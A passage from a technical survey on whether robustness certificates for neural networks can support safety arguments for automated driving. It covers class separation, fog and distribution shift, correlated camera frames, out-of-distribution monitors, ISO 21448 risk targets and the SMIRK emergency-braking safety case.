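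For a certificate, a radius that is too small is a less serious error than one that is too large. If the radius is below ε*(x) and the certified answer is right at the centre, the answer is right throughout the ball, and the only drawback is that the ball is small. But ε*(x) differs from image to image and nobody knows its value, although a successful alteration gives an upper limit on it. One radius for a whole test set will be too large for some images, and the radii in use are not obviously cautious. Dong and colleagues used 0.3 for digits in their reliability model, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still reported certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 as well as 0.1 in 2026.

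Altered digits of this kind hardly ever occur in ordinary use, so q may be tiny even where a ball contains many of them. They mainly undermine the claim that the network is right under *any* perturbation within ε, which is what certified accuracy adds to plain accuracy. How people judge large changes that do not change a network's answer also remains poorly measured. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), nobody has yet applied the usual controlled tests of human perception to such changes.

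### Whether real classes lie far enough apart

The best-known reply is that the correct label does not change within the usual radii, because real classes are further apart than that. It relies on the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, and on their theorem about classes at least 2r apart, a property they call r-separation. The classifier in the proof assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. Any input within r of a stop sign is then at least r from every other kind of sign, so the classifier labels every member of each class correctly and gives the same label to all inputs within r of that member.

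The smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.737 for digits and 0.180 for Restricted ImageNet, compared with typical radii of 0.1 and 0.005. For SVHN it was 0.094 after three problem images out of 73,257 were removed. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that only eight of 13 datasets were fully separated. In the other five, 68% to 97% of the points remained after removing those too close to another class, and the separation could be as small as 0.00001.

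These distances are only between images in the dataset. Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so the theorem allows certificates for digits at a radius of 0.3, yet people read some digits differently after changes of 0.3. Both hold because the altered digits are not in MNIST, and the nearest-class rule gives them the label of the closest stored image even when people see another digit. Separation therefore guarantees that certificates do not contradict the dataset or each other, but not that they give the correct label to images between the stored ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the whole distribution while their measurements cover only a sample, and that standard datasets are quite clean.

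Photographs show the same gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, and asked people to label the images that fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, although the smallest distance measured between classes in CIFAR-10 is more than three times what this radius requires. The human study was small. The share may also be lower for other kinds of perturbation, because attacks on robust networks are especially likely to mislead people too. From fitted curves, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much data and computing power developers use.

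Training may not find a robust and accurate classifier even where one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and simple training reaches 100% ordinary accuracy, but learning the robust classifier takes more data.

Separation fails outright in several situations that are ordinary on a road.

Fog reduces contrast. Suppose two images are identical except that one shows a 30 sign and the other an 80 sign, and that in clear air they differ by at most 0.8 in any colour value. In a fog that lets 10% of the light through at 50 metres, Koschmieder's law makes the difference smaller than 16/255 beyond about 55 metres. Balls of radius 8/255 around the two images then overlap, so a network whose answer is constant within each ball must give both images the same answer, which is wrong for at least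 one of them.

Distance has a similar effect. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.6 metres wide fills 30 pixels at 20 metres and three pixels at 200 metres, too few to tell a 3 from an 8. Every object the car approaches is at first too small in the image to identify.

When a parked van completely hides a pedestrian, the image is the same as it would be without the pedestrian, so the distance between the two classes is zero. Some visible objects are also ambiguous. A faint line on the asphalt may be a worn lane marking that still applies or an old one that road workers did not fully remove, and the correct steering depends on which it is.

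### Images that fit two labels

Any classifier must get some images wrong if the same image can belong to two classes, as with the dirty speed limit sign that could be a 30 or an 80. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach, the average of these unavoidable errors over all inputs. Zhang and Sun study how it changes when the classifier must also be robust. Every point in the ball around an image must then have that image's label, so labels conflict where balls of different classes overlap. They model this by averaging each class's distribution over the ball and prove that this cannot lower the Bayes error. On two artificial datasets with two input variables each, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%.

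From the averaged distributions they calculate an upper limit on the certified accuracy of any classifier, whatever its design.

| Data | Radius | Upper limit | Certified accuracy of their network | Also right on sampled neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-moons (artificial) | 0.15 | 85.7% | 84.2% | practically 0% |
| Clothing | 0.1 | 75.0% | 73.8% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.5% | 60.1% | 54.3% |

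The best published certified accuracy cited for CIFAR-10 is 62.84%, from 2023. The last column comes closest to measuring exactness in the ball, because it counts an image only if the network is also right on a large number of random neighbours, judged by the neighbours' own labels. Nobody had labelled these neighbours, so their labels presumably came from the estimated class distributions. For clothing, this stricter count removes more than two fifths of the certified images.

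A limit on accuracy must logically exist wherever the same image can belong to two classes, but the figure of 67.5% for CIFAR-10 is probably too low. Zhang and Sun had to estimate how ten classes of photographs are distributed over 3,072 dimensions by placing a smooth bump on each image, so the overlap between classes depends partly on the width of the bumps. Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255, four times the radius used for the limit. Attacks can miss failures, so this does not prove the limit wrong. But for the limit to hold, the attacks would have to have missed failures on at least 6.5% of the images.

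A limit remains, though a looser one, if a model only has to answer correctly under most random perturbations. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), the unavoidable error is then at least the Bayes error for robustness to every perturbation in a much smaller ball.

Because classes overlap on the road, λ has a minimum that neither training nor proof can lower as long as the network has to name a class. If the network may answer "unknown", it can avoid the error, but the car then needs a safe response to that answer.

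### Where a right answer could come from

A written specification states in advance which answer is right for which inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate its use with an artificial task, telling apart points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They examined a classifier that ignored ten of the 500 coordinates and was still almost 100% accurate on test data. Because a point's distance to the centre determines the right answer, they could show that every point on the inner sphere can be moved to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer, an error the test data had hardly revealed.

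Traffic law provides part of such a specification for road signs, since it prescribes their shapes, colours and symbols. It does not specify how much snow makes a sign unreadable, and no document defines which images show a pedestrian. Engineers can write partial requirements, for example that the estimated position of a parked car must not jump by ten metres between two frames, but a detector that never reports the car would also meet that requirement.

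A physical model computes the image from a known scene, so each image comes with its correct answer, including distances and positions that class labels leave out. The pose-estimation proofs by Santa Cruz and colleagues rely on this for flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs. Pedestrians vary too much in build, clothing and posture for an exact model. A physical model might also ease the trade-off between the two kinds of error. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) shows that both kinds of attack direction vanish if the network's output changes with the image at exactly the same rate as the true answer. A model of the scene could supply those rates.

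However, a model takes the required answer from the scene, even when the image does not show the object. For a stop sign in dense fog, the required answer is "stop sign", although the image is uniform grey and would look the same without the sign. No network can answer correctly in both cases, so engineers have to decide below what visibility the required answer should be "unknown".

The third possible source is a trusted reference system, as the advisory table is for ACAS Xu. Perception has several partial ones. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can check an object's position but not what is printed on a sign, and fog scatters its pulses. A detailed map lists permanent signs but not roadworks or pedestrians. People can judge almost any image, but they do not always agree. For 12 of the 100 digits that the algorithm altered at ε = 0.3, fewer than 70% of the judges agreed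 on any one answer. All of these references also cover only one recorded scene at a time, whereas a certificate covers every image in a region. A second network could label as many images as needed, but its labels would need the same justification. So does the classifier's vote on empty cells in the Liverpool method.

Developers would have to assume that the correct answer is the same throughout each certified region, and test that assumption. They could draw certified regions at random and have people search each one for an image they would label differently. If they found none in 299 regions, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the regions contain an image that this search would find. The result depends heavily on how the search is done. On digits at ε = 0.4, an algorithm changed the label of 37% of the images, while a person with a pixel editor changed the label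 of 88%.

Even where the certified answer is correct throughout a region, the program in the car may give a different one because of the rounding differences that Szász and colleagues exploited in 2025. In one of their examples, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

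## Whether the input distribution holds on the road

Both probabilities in the limit λ ≤ 1 − Op(U) + q depend on the operational profile, and so do all failure rates that engineers obtain by sampling or by weighting cells. The profile is often the weakest input to these calculations because it has to describe traffic and weather that the vehicle has not yet encountered.

### A condition that makes up 0.1% of driving

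Suppose that 0.1% of driving takes place in very dense fog, that the network errs on half of its images there, and that it never errs anywhere else. Then

$$\lambda = 0.001\times 0.5 = 5\times10^{-4}$$

If the target is 10⁻⁴, the error rate from fog alone is five times too high, and errors in other conditions can only add to it. Developers would have to bring the failure rate in fog down to 10%, or show that such fog makes up no more than 0.02% of driving.

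A balanced test set doesn't help with the second option. With 1,000 images from each of ten conditions, including fog, the network makes 500 errors and the test error is 5%, a hundred times the true λ. If fog made up 1% of driving instead of 0.1%, λ would be ten times higher, but the test error would still be 5%. A random sample of 10,000 road images reflects how common fog is, but contains only about ten foggy images from which to estimate the failure rate in fog.

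Object detectors can miss more than half of the objects in heavy fog, so an assumed error rate of one half is not pessimistic. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) tested detectors on driving images with synthetic fog. In very heavy fog, recall (the share of objects detected) was 0.076. Training a separate model for that density raised recall to 0.232, so the detector still missed about three quarters of the objects. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector's mean average precision fell from 0.567 in clear sky to 0.022 in heavy fog. Training on a mixture of clear and foggy images raised the heavy-fog figure to 0.093 but lowered the clear-sky figure to 0.515. Some of the missed objects were probably invisible to people too, so a better network could not avoid all of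 these misses.

### Frames from the same scene

The binomial limits assume that the images are independent, but a camera that takes ten images a second records nearly the same scene in consecutive frames. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

Suppose developers test a network on 30,000 frames from 300 scenes of ten seconds each, 50 minutes of driving, and find no errors. If the errors on any two frames of a scene have correlation r, the 100 frames of each scene carry the information of 100/(1 + 99r) independent frames, as far as the precision of an average is concerned. Applying the zero-failure rule to this effective sample size gives a rough limit on λ:

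| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Limit on λ at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | about 15,100 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% |

r cannot be estimated from a test without errors, so the cautious choice is to count each scene as one observation. The limit then holds without the formula, because the share of failing frames cannot exceed the share of scenes with at least one failing frame if all scenes are equally long. Supporting λ ≤ 10⁻⁴ requires 29,956 error-free scenes, or about three million frames and 83 hours of driving.

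Even that is optimistic if the scenes come from a few long drives, because scenes from the same drive share the weather, the road and the state of the camera. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* lists clustering by route and weather among its limitations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) similarly criticizes road-safety statistics for often assuming a constant failure rate and independent miles, even though software and surroundings change.

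### What a certificate protects against

Local certificates protect a failure rate against one kind of error in the profile. Let P be the distribution of the tested images and Q that of the images on the road, and suppose that Q results from P by moving each image by at most ε, in any direction, without changing its correct label. If a is the probability under P that an image is certified correct at radius ε, then the failure rate under Q is at most 1 − a.

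Now take a road image x′ that came from x. If the network errs on x′, then x cannot be certified correct, because x′ lies in its ball. Errors on the road are therefore at most as frequent as images without such a certificate:

$$\Pr_Q\big[f(x')\ne y\big]\ \le\ \Pr_P\big[x\ \text{not certified correct}\big]\ =\ 1-a$$

Suppose each image x from the test distribution P can be paired with an image x′ from the road distribution Q that differs from it by at most ε. If the network is certified correct at x within radius ε, its answer f(x′) also matches the correct label for x. The 10.5% limit in the earlier example, where 9,000 of 10,000 fresh images were certified correct, therefore also covers an ageing sensor that changes each image by at most ε. The smallest ε that allows such a pairing is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between P and Q.

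Real shifts rarely keep every image within ε of the original. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows a share η of the inputs to change arbitrarily while the rest move by at most ε. The paper uses this model of shift to adjust prediction sets, which contain the correct answer with a stated probability, but the model also extends the argument above. The arbitrary changes can add at most η to the error rate, so the limit becomes 1 − a + η.

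The extra term η can loosen the limit on λ considerably. In the earlier example of a sign classifier that moves to a region with more snow, 9% of the images change from daylight to snow, far outside any ball, so η is 0.09. Without using certificates, the limit on λ rises from 0.28% to 9.28%, although the true rate in the new region is 1.17%. If developers know the failure rate in each condition, recalculating the weighted sum is much more accurate. A target of 10⁻⁴ also requires η to stay below 10⁻⁴, which raises the same problem as rare fog.

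### Shifts measured by their average size

A weaker assumption limits only the average distance that images move, so some may move far if others move little. If that average is d, at most a share d/ε of the images can move further than ε, so the certificates still imply that λ is at most 1 − a + d/ε. With a radius of 8/255, an average move of one colour step (1/255) raises this limit by 12.5 percentage points.

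Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtain a guarantee without certifying individual images. Their system adds random noise to each input before classifying it. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, in pixel values from 0 to 1, and images move by an average Euclidean distance of at most d, the system's accuracy drops by at most

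$$\psi(d)=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function. The reason is that the noisy versions of two nearby images overlap, so the network often receives the same input from either. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 costs at most 8 percentage points and a shift of 1 at most 68.

Fog is a much larger shift. The smallest steering network of Ghalan and colleagues takes 7,056 colour values. If fog changes them by 0.1 on average, the image moves a Euclidean distance of at least 0.1 × √7056 = 8.4, and the guarantee is vacuous. If only 1% of the images become foggy, the average distance is 0.084 and the guarantee allows accuracy to fall by 6.7 points. But changing 1% of the images can lower accuracy by at most one point, so for rare, large changes the guarantee is weaker than the bound from counting the changed images.

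Even thin fog changes an image by more than the usual certificate radius. *FogDrive* (2026) contains simulated driving scenes in clear weather and in fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the light gets through. With that definition and a fog brightness of 0.8, the thinnest of these fogs raises the brightness of a dark car 20 metres away from 0.2 to 0.38 by Koschmieder's law, which is 47 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A certificate with a radius of eight steps would cover the change only if the car were closer than about three metres.

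The name of a condition is a poor guide to how much the condition shifts the input distribution. Ghalan and colleagues found that low sun, which sounds like the mildest of their conditions, was the strongest disturbance on the arterial road, because it left the whole road in the shadow of the terrain with no artificial light.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average loss instead of the error rate. If the average squared distance that inputs move is at most b, then with high probability

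$$\text{worst average loss}\ \le\ \gamma b+\text{average of}\ \max_{x'}\big(\text{loss}(x')-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big)+\text{sampling term}$$

where γ is a penalty that the developer chooses. For handwritten digits, their γ was about 0.37. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so a loss limit above 0.69 says nothing about the error rate. The first term alone reaches that level at b = 1.9, a typical move of 1.4, whereas the average digit image has a Euclidean length of 9.2. They claim only small to moderate robustness, and warn that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use. Their plots of the certificate omit the sampling term.

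Comparing networks by a limit on their loss can also rank them wrongly. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for common losses, a classifier that errs on nearly everything under the worst permitted shift can have a lower worst-case loss than one that never errs. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines a limit on the average shift with bounds from neural network verifiers, but these bounds also apply to the loss.

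Kumar and colleagues get better results when they measure distance by the settings of a transformation instead of by pixels. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they certified an accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size, using a system that picks one colour channel at random. They leave weather to future work. Their method requires that applying two transformations in a row is equivalent to applying one with their settings added. Fog modelled by Koschmieder's law meets this requirement, because adding fog of density β₁ and then β₂ gives fog of density β₁ + β₂. A system could therefore add fog of random density to each image, with visibilities down to 50 metres. By their formula for uniform noise, an average increase in density equal to that of fog with 500 metres' visibility would then lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The system would need the distance to every object in the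 live image, and the added fog would lower its accuracy. Fog generated with Koschmieder's law was also a poor substitute for rendered fog in the steering study.

### Estimating the profile from a fleet

Cars already on the road can record how often each condition occurs without anyone labelling the objects in the images. But the number of recorded kilometres overstates how much is known about the weather, because cars in the same city on the same day share it. If 1,000 cars drive in one city for 100 days and one day is foggy, the share of foggy days is estimated from one foggy day in 100. The exact 95% interval for that share is 0.03% to 5.4%. If the network errs on half of all foggy images, fog contributes between 0.01% and 2.7% to the overall failure rate. Data from other cities and more years would narrow this range, but another thousand cars in the same city would hardly change it. Foggy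 days also tend to come in groups, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Recordings also depend on who is driving and when. According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), dense traffic in fog is difficult to record because fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out. A robotaxi service that keeps running in fog would drive in a different mix of conditions from the private cars that supplied the data.

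Some conditions will be missing from the log altogether. If a particular condition has not occurred in 10,000 independent scenes, then with 95% confidence it makes up at most 0.03% of driving. That limit applies to one condition named in advance, however, and many may be missing. The Good–Turing method estimates their combined share of driving from the conditions seen exactly once. If 40 of the 10,000 scenes each show a combination of weather, road and traffic seen only once, the method estimates that about 0.4% of future scenes will show combinations missing from the log, which is 40 times a target of 10⁻⁴. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers distinguish conditions. ISO 21448 treats the missing conditions as unknown scenarios, and the estimate does not show how the network will behave in them.

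Dong and colleagues propose continuing to estimate the parameters of their reliability model while the system is in use. If the images within a condition change, for example because a country redesigns its signs, reweighting the conditions is not enough and developers need new tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* therefore restricts its results to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment, unless the statistical model accounts for such changes.

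### Checking the conditions while driving

A car can monitor whether it is still inside its ODD by comparing measured conditions with fixed limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for automated valet parking. It divides fog into five bands of visibility, from more than 1,610 metres to less than 60 metres, and sets similar bands for rain, snow, light and speed. A Bayesian network, which represents how probabilities depend on one another, then combines the measured conditions with evidence about the data and the detector to estimate the probability that the detector works safely.

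They also refine the limits automatically from simulated drives, but the results need checking. If fog is measured in metres of visibility, as in their table of limits, one pair of rules for fast driving in heavy rain puts visibilities up to 2,615 metres inside the ODD and better visibilities outside it. This looks like an accident of the simulated sample.

Christensen and colleagues derive an ODD from data and choose its boundary threshold from held-out records, which gives a statistical guarantee that the monitor excludes no more than a chosen share of normal conditions. The method has no corresponding guarantee for detecting departures from the ODD, but it shrinks the boundary until it excludes all recorded examples of conditions outside the ODD.

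Such a boundary cannot detect that snow has become ten times more common, because snow was already inside the ODD. Detecting that change requires counting snowy days over weeks. If the profile assumes snow on 1% of days, the probability of three or more snowy days in a month would be only 0.3% if days were independent.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the boundary of an ODD does not always align with the boundary of the network's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes inputs that lie inside the ODD but are unlike anything in the training data. A weather sensor would not detect these inputs, but out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch them by using the network's own response to an image to compute how unusual the image is.

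*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested three such detectors on four networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of normal images that a detector rejects when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of out-of-distribution images.

| Foreign images | Normal images rejected |
|---|---|
| Other photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 46–72% |
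| House numbers (SVHN) | 10–67% |
| Random noise, three of the networks | 1–27% |
| Random noise, the fourth network (VGG16) | 98–100% |

On the fourth network, even the best detector rated a noise image as more unusual than a normal photograph only 33% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These are older detectors on small photographs, and their settings were not tuned to each network. Studies of monitors in vehicles provide few figures that could replace these. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that its monitors detected scenes unlike the training data and disagreements between perception systems. But the evaluation was qualitative and did not test the automatic switch to a fallback. Quantitative tests and tests on public roads are still to come.

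Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the images from the rare fog, and the car responds safely each time. The fog's contribution to λ then drops from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, assuming the network still errs on half of the missed images. If the monitor also rejects 1% of normal images, far fewer than in the table, only about one alarm in twelve comes from fog, and the car must respond to all of them. Developers also need foggy images to measure the 95%. They can't measure how often the monitor misses a condition that nobody has recorded.

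## Using the resulting figure in an ISO 21448 safety argument

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. If engineers have found that the camera system misses pedestrians against a low sun, that scenario is known and hazardous. If a mirrored lorry causes the same failure but nobody has noticed yet, that scenario is unknown and hazardous. The other two classes are the known and unknown scenarios that the vehicle handles safely. Developers try to shrink both hazardous classes and must show that the remaining risk in each is acceptable.

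### The clauses that deal with risk

In the current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), clause 6.5 covers the acceptance criteria, clause 10.7 the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios, and clause 11.3 the residual risk from unknown ones. Clause 12 brings the results together and ends with a recommendation on release.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the order of these steps. Engineers first check the known hazardous scenarios against the requirements. They then search for unknown ones, and any they find become known scenarios and go through the process again. Finally, they estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet further unknown scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to modify the function.

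ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, which ISO refers to a separate standard on vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434. This removes one of the main reasons for wanting a certificate, since a guarantee against every change within ε is most valuable when an attacker is searching for the worst one. Robustness still matters, because ISO lists a lack of robustness to sensor variations and diverse environmental conditions among the causes of hazardous behaviour. Certificates at today's radii could be evidence of robustness to small sensor errors, but hardly to weather.

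A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, and ISO had reached the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026. Several stages of comment and voting normally follow, so the 2022 edition remains the reference for now.

### Turning a tolerable risk into a test target

According to Burton, ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, and validation targets. The criterion sets how much risk is tolerable. A validation target is the result that tests or analysis must reach before developers may claim to have met the criterion. The manufacturer has to choose the numbers, and safety engineers use several principles to choose them.

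One acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, which requires the automated vehicle to cause less harm than an average human driver. ISO recommended this approach in the technical report *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), which it withdrew in 2025. A similar principle from French railways, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), compares a new system with the existing one. The British principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires developers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so it doesn't yield a fixed number. The German principle MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") limits the risk that a system adds for any one person to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

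Suppose a manufacturer wants to match human drivers and takes the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. All the other figures in this example are illustrative. The manufacturer allots a tenth of the total to one hazardous event, the car failing to brake for a pedestrian in its path, and assumes that one such event in ten is fatal. The acceptance criterion for the event is then

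$$\frac{0.1\times3.3\times10^{-7}}{0.1}=3.3\times10^{-7}\ \text{events per hour}$$

By the zero-failure rule, a matching validation target is about 9.2 million hours, or 275 million miles, of driving without an event. This is the same distance as for fatalities in general, because the two factors of one tenth cancel. Few developers could drive that far for every software version. Splitting the event into factors, each with its own validation target, seems to avoid this problem.

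### From a missed image to a hazardous event

Suppose the car has one second in which it must decide to brake, and the camera delivers ten images in that second. The rate of hazardous events per hour is

$$H=k\cdot d\cdot\lambda_p\cdot s\cdot m$$

| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| k | Encounters per hour with a pedestrian near the road | 10 |
| d | Share of encounters in which the pedestrian steps into the car's path | 0.01 |
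| λₚ | Probability that the camera network misses this pedestrian on the first of the ten images | 0.001 |
| s | Probability that it then misses the pedestrian on the other nine as well | 0.1 |
| m | Probability that radar and lidar then miss the pedestrian too | 0.01 |

The product is 10⁻⁷ events per hour, a third of the maximum rate the criterion allows. The formula is exact if each factor is conditional on the ones before it.

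Engineers cannot use the failure probability λ over all images in place of λₚ. With these figures, a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every ten hours. If the pedestrian is in view for three seconds, 30 of the 360,000 images taken in those ten hours show the pedestrian. A network that missed the pedestrian in all 30 and made no other mistake would have λ = 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ and would pass a test for λ ≤ 10⁻⁴. The tests and certificates therefore have to be about images of pedestrians in the car's path.

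The factor s depends on how strongly errors persist from one image to the next. If errors on different images were independent, s would be 0.001 to the ninth power, practically zero, but errors can be far from independent. In tests by Borg and colleagues, the detector missed 0.14% of the images with a pedestrian within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more of them. The observed share was 0.13%, about 70 times higher.

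### What an uncertified tenth does to the result

Verification can bound at most one factor of the chain, λₚ. Even if certificates with correct answers covered 90% of the images of pedestrians in the car's path, which is a very generous assumption, the upper bound on λₚ would still be 0.1.

| Case | λₚ | s | m | Hazardous events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the chain above | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
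| 10% of the images lack a certificate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| The uncertified images come in long stretches, such as fog | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| The fog also impairs the other sensors | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The uncertified 10% of images alone puts the result at 30 times the acceptance criterion. The last two rows are more realistic, because uncertified images probably resemble each other, so errors on them would tend to last, and because fog also scatters lidar pulses. The limit is then 6,000 times the criterion. Even with the original values for s and m, certificates would have to cover 99.67% of the images to meet the criterion without any other evidence about λₚ.

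Testing could support λₚ ≤ 0.001 with 2,995 error-free encounters, each with a different pedestrian stepping into the vehicle's path. Collecting them on the road would take about 30,000 hours, which is feasible for a fleet, and developers could stage some of them.

The factor m is much harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the other sensors fail in at most 1% of cases, engineers need 299 cases in which the camera lost a pedestrian for the whole second and another sensor detected the pedestrian. With the values above, such a loss occurs once in 100,000 hours, so collecting 299 would take about 30 million hours of driving. That is over three times the driving needed to show directly that the system meets the acceptance criterion. Developers can produce camera failures deliberately, for example by covering the lens, but the other sensors might work better in those tests than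 in the fog that blinds the camera on a real road.

Splitting the hazard into factors therefore shifts the testing burden onto the combined failures, much as Butler and Finelli found for redundant software. A certificate for the camera network does not reduce this burden. Closed-loop proofs do better because they follow a system through time and account for persistent errors, but they exist only for networks with simple inputs or for simulated scenes.

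### Burton's leap of faith

Burton offers a framework for combining evidence of different kinds. He writes a safety requirement as a guarantee G that the component must meet whenever certain assumptions A about its surroundings hold. The acceptance criterion AC is then a minimum probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\,A(x)\,\wedge\,G(x)}\mathrm{Op}(x)}{\sum_{x:\,A(x)}\mathrm{Op}(x)}\ \ge\ \mathrm{AC}$$

The left side is the probability that the component meets its guarantee, given that the assumptions hold. If the assumption is that a pedestrian is in the car's path and the guarantee is that the network detects the pedestrian, the left side is 1 − λₚ. Nobody can perfectly describe the operational profile for automated driving, so Burton instead uses the measured share of failures among recorded inputs. This gives every recorded input the same weight, so he asks engineers to choose inputs that reflect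 the expected distribution.

Burton expects that such measurements alone will typically not be enough, so he adds three other categories of evidence: tests of specific weaknesses, such as a lack of robustness or errors that come in sequences; the effectiveness of measures during operation, such as comparing the camera with other sensors; and the effect of design decisions, such as the choice of training data. Each tested property has its own validation target, and if the component meets all of them, engineers infer that the acceptance criterion holds too. He calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible.

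For measures during operation, he also requires a diagnostic coverage, the share of errors of a given kind that the measure catches. In the chain above, m = 0.01 means a diagnostic coverage of 99%. He warns that there may be no effective measure during operation for some kinds of error, such as missed objects, in which case the network itself has to be better.

In his example of a pedestrian detector, robustness certificates are a measure against missing pedestrians because of minor changes to the input. The metric is the "certifiable perturbation strength", a radius. His framework contains no rule for converting a radius into a probability, so this step belongs to the leap of faith. He gives no values for the radius, the failure rate or the acceptance criterion. He insists that engineers argue for a clear correlation between the property they measure and the remaining safety-relevant failures.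 The MNIST experiments by Tramèr and colleagues show why certificates need this argument, since the certified network often disagreed with people inside its certified balls.

### The safety case for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK to demonstrate automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for an object that is not a pedestrian.

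The ODD is deliberately minimal. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The safety case still consists of 34 documents and other items of evidence, such as datasets and test logs.

The requirements for the pedestrian detector are numerical. The table compares four of them with the results on the verification data, about 209,000 simulated images not used in training.

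| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row shows that the complete system does not meet its written requirement, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all of them. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences the detector misses the pedestrian in no more than one image in five. The system failed in 2.3% of sequences, but it passed the test because the test allowed 3% to fail instead of 1%.

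The misses are also unevenly distributed, which the average does not show. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the only adult man in the verification data, a road worker. By the published counts, the system missed him on roughly 9% of the close-range images, which is above the 7% limit. The anomaly detector had presumably never seen clothing like his in training. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly once it has rejected it, so after one wrong rejection it ignores the pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, which means s = 1 in the chain above. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking, but it has made missed pedestrians more likely. Engineers would not see this in the chain if they took λₚ and s from tests of the pedestrian detector alone.

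Robustness was a large part of the safety case, but the evidence for it came only from tests. The requirements were that the detector work regardless of a pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance, and the engineers checked this by evaluating subsets of the data, such as children, runners and people at the edge of the image. Their method, AMLAS from the University of York, allows either tests or formal verification, and they chose tests because these are much more mature for networks of this type. The camera image has about 1.1 million colour values, nearly as many as the input of the Collins Aerospace network on which α,β-CROWN proved nothing in 2025.

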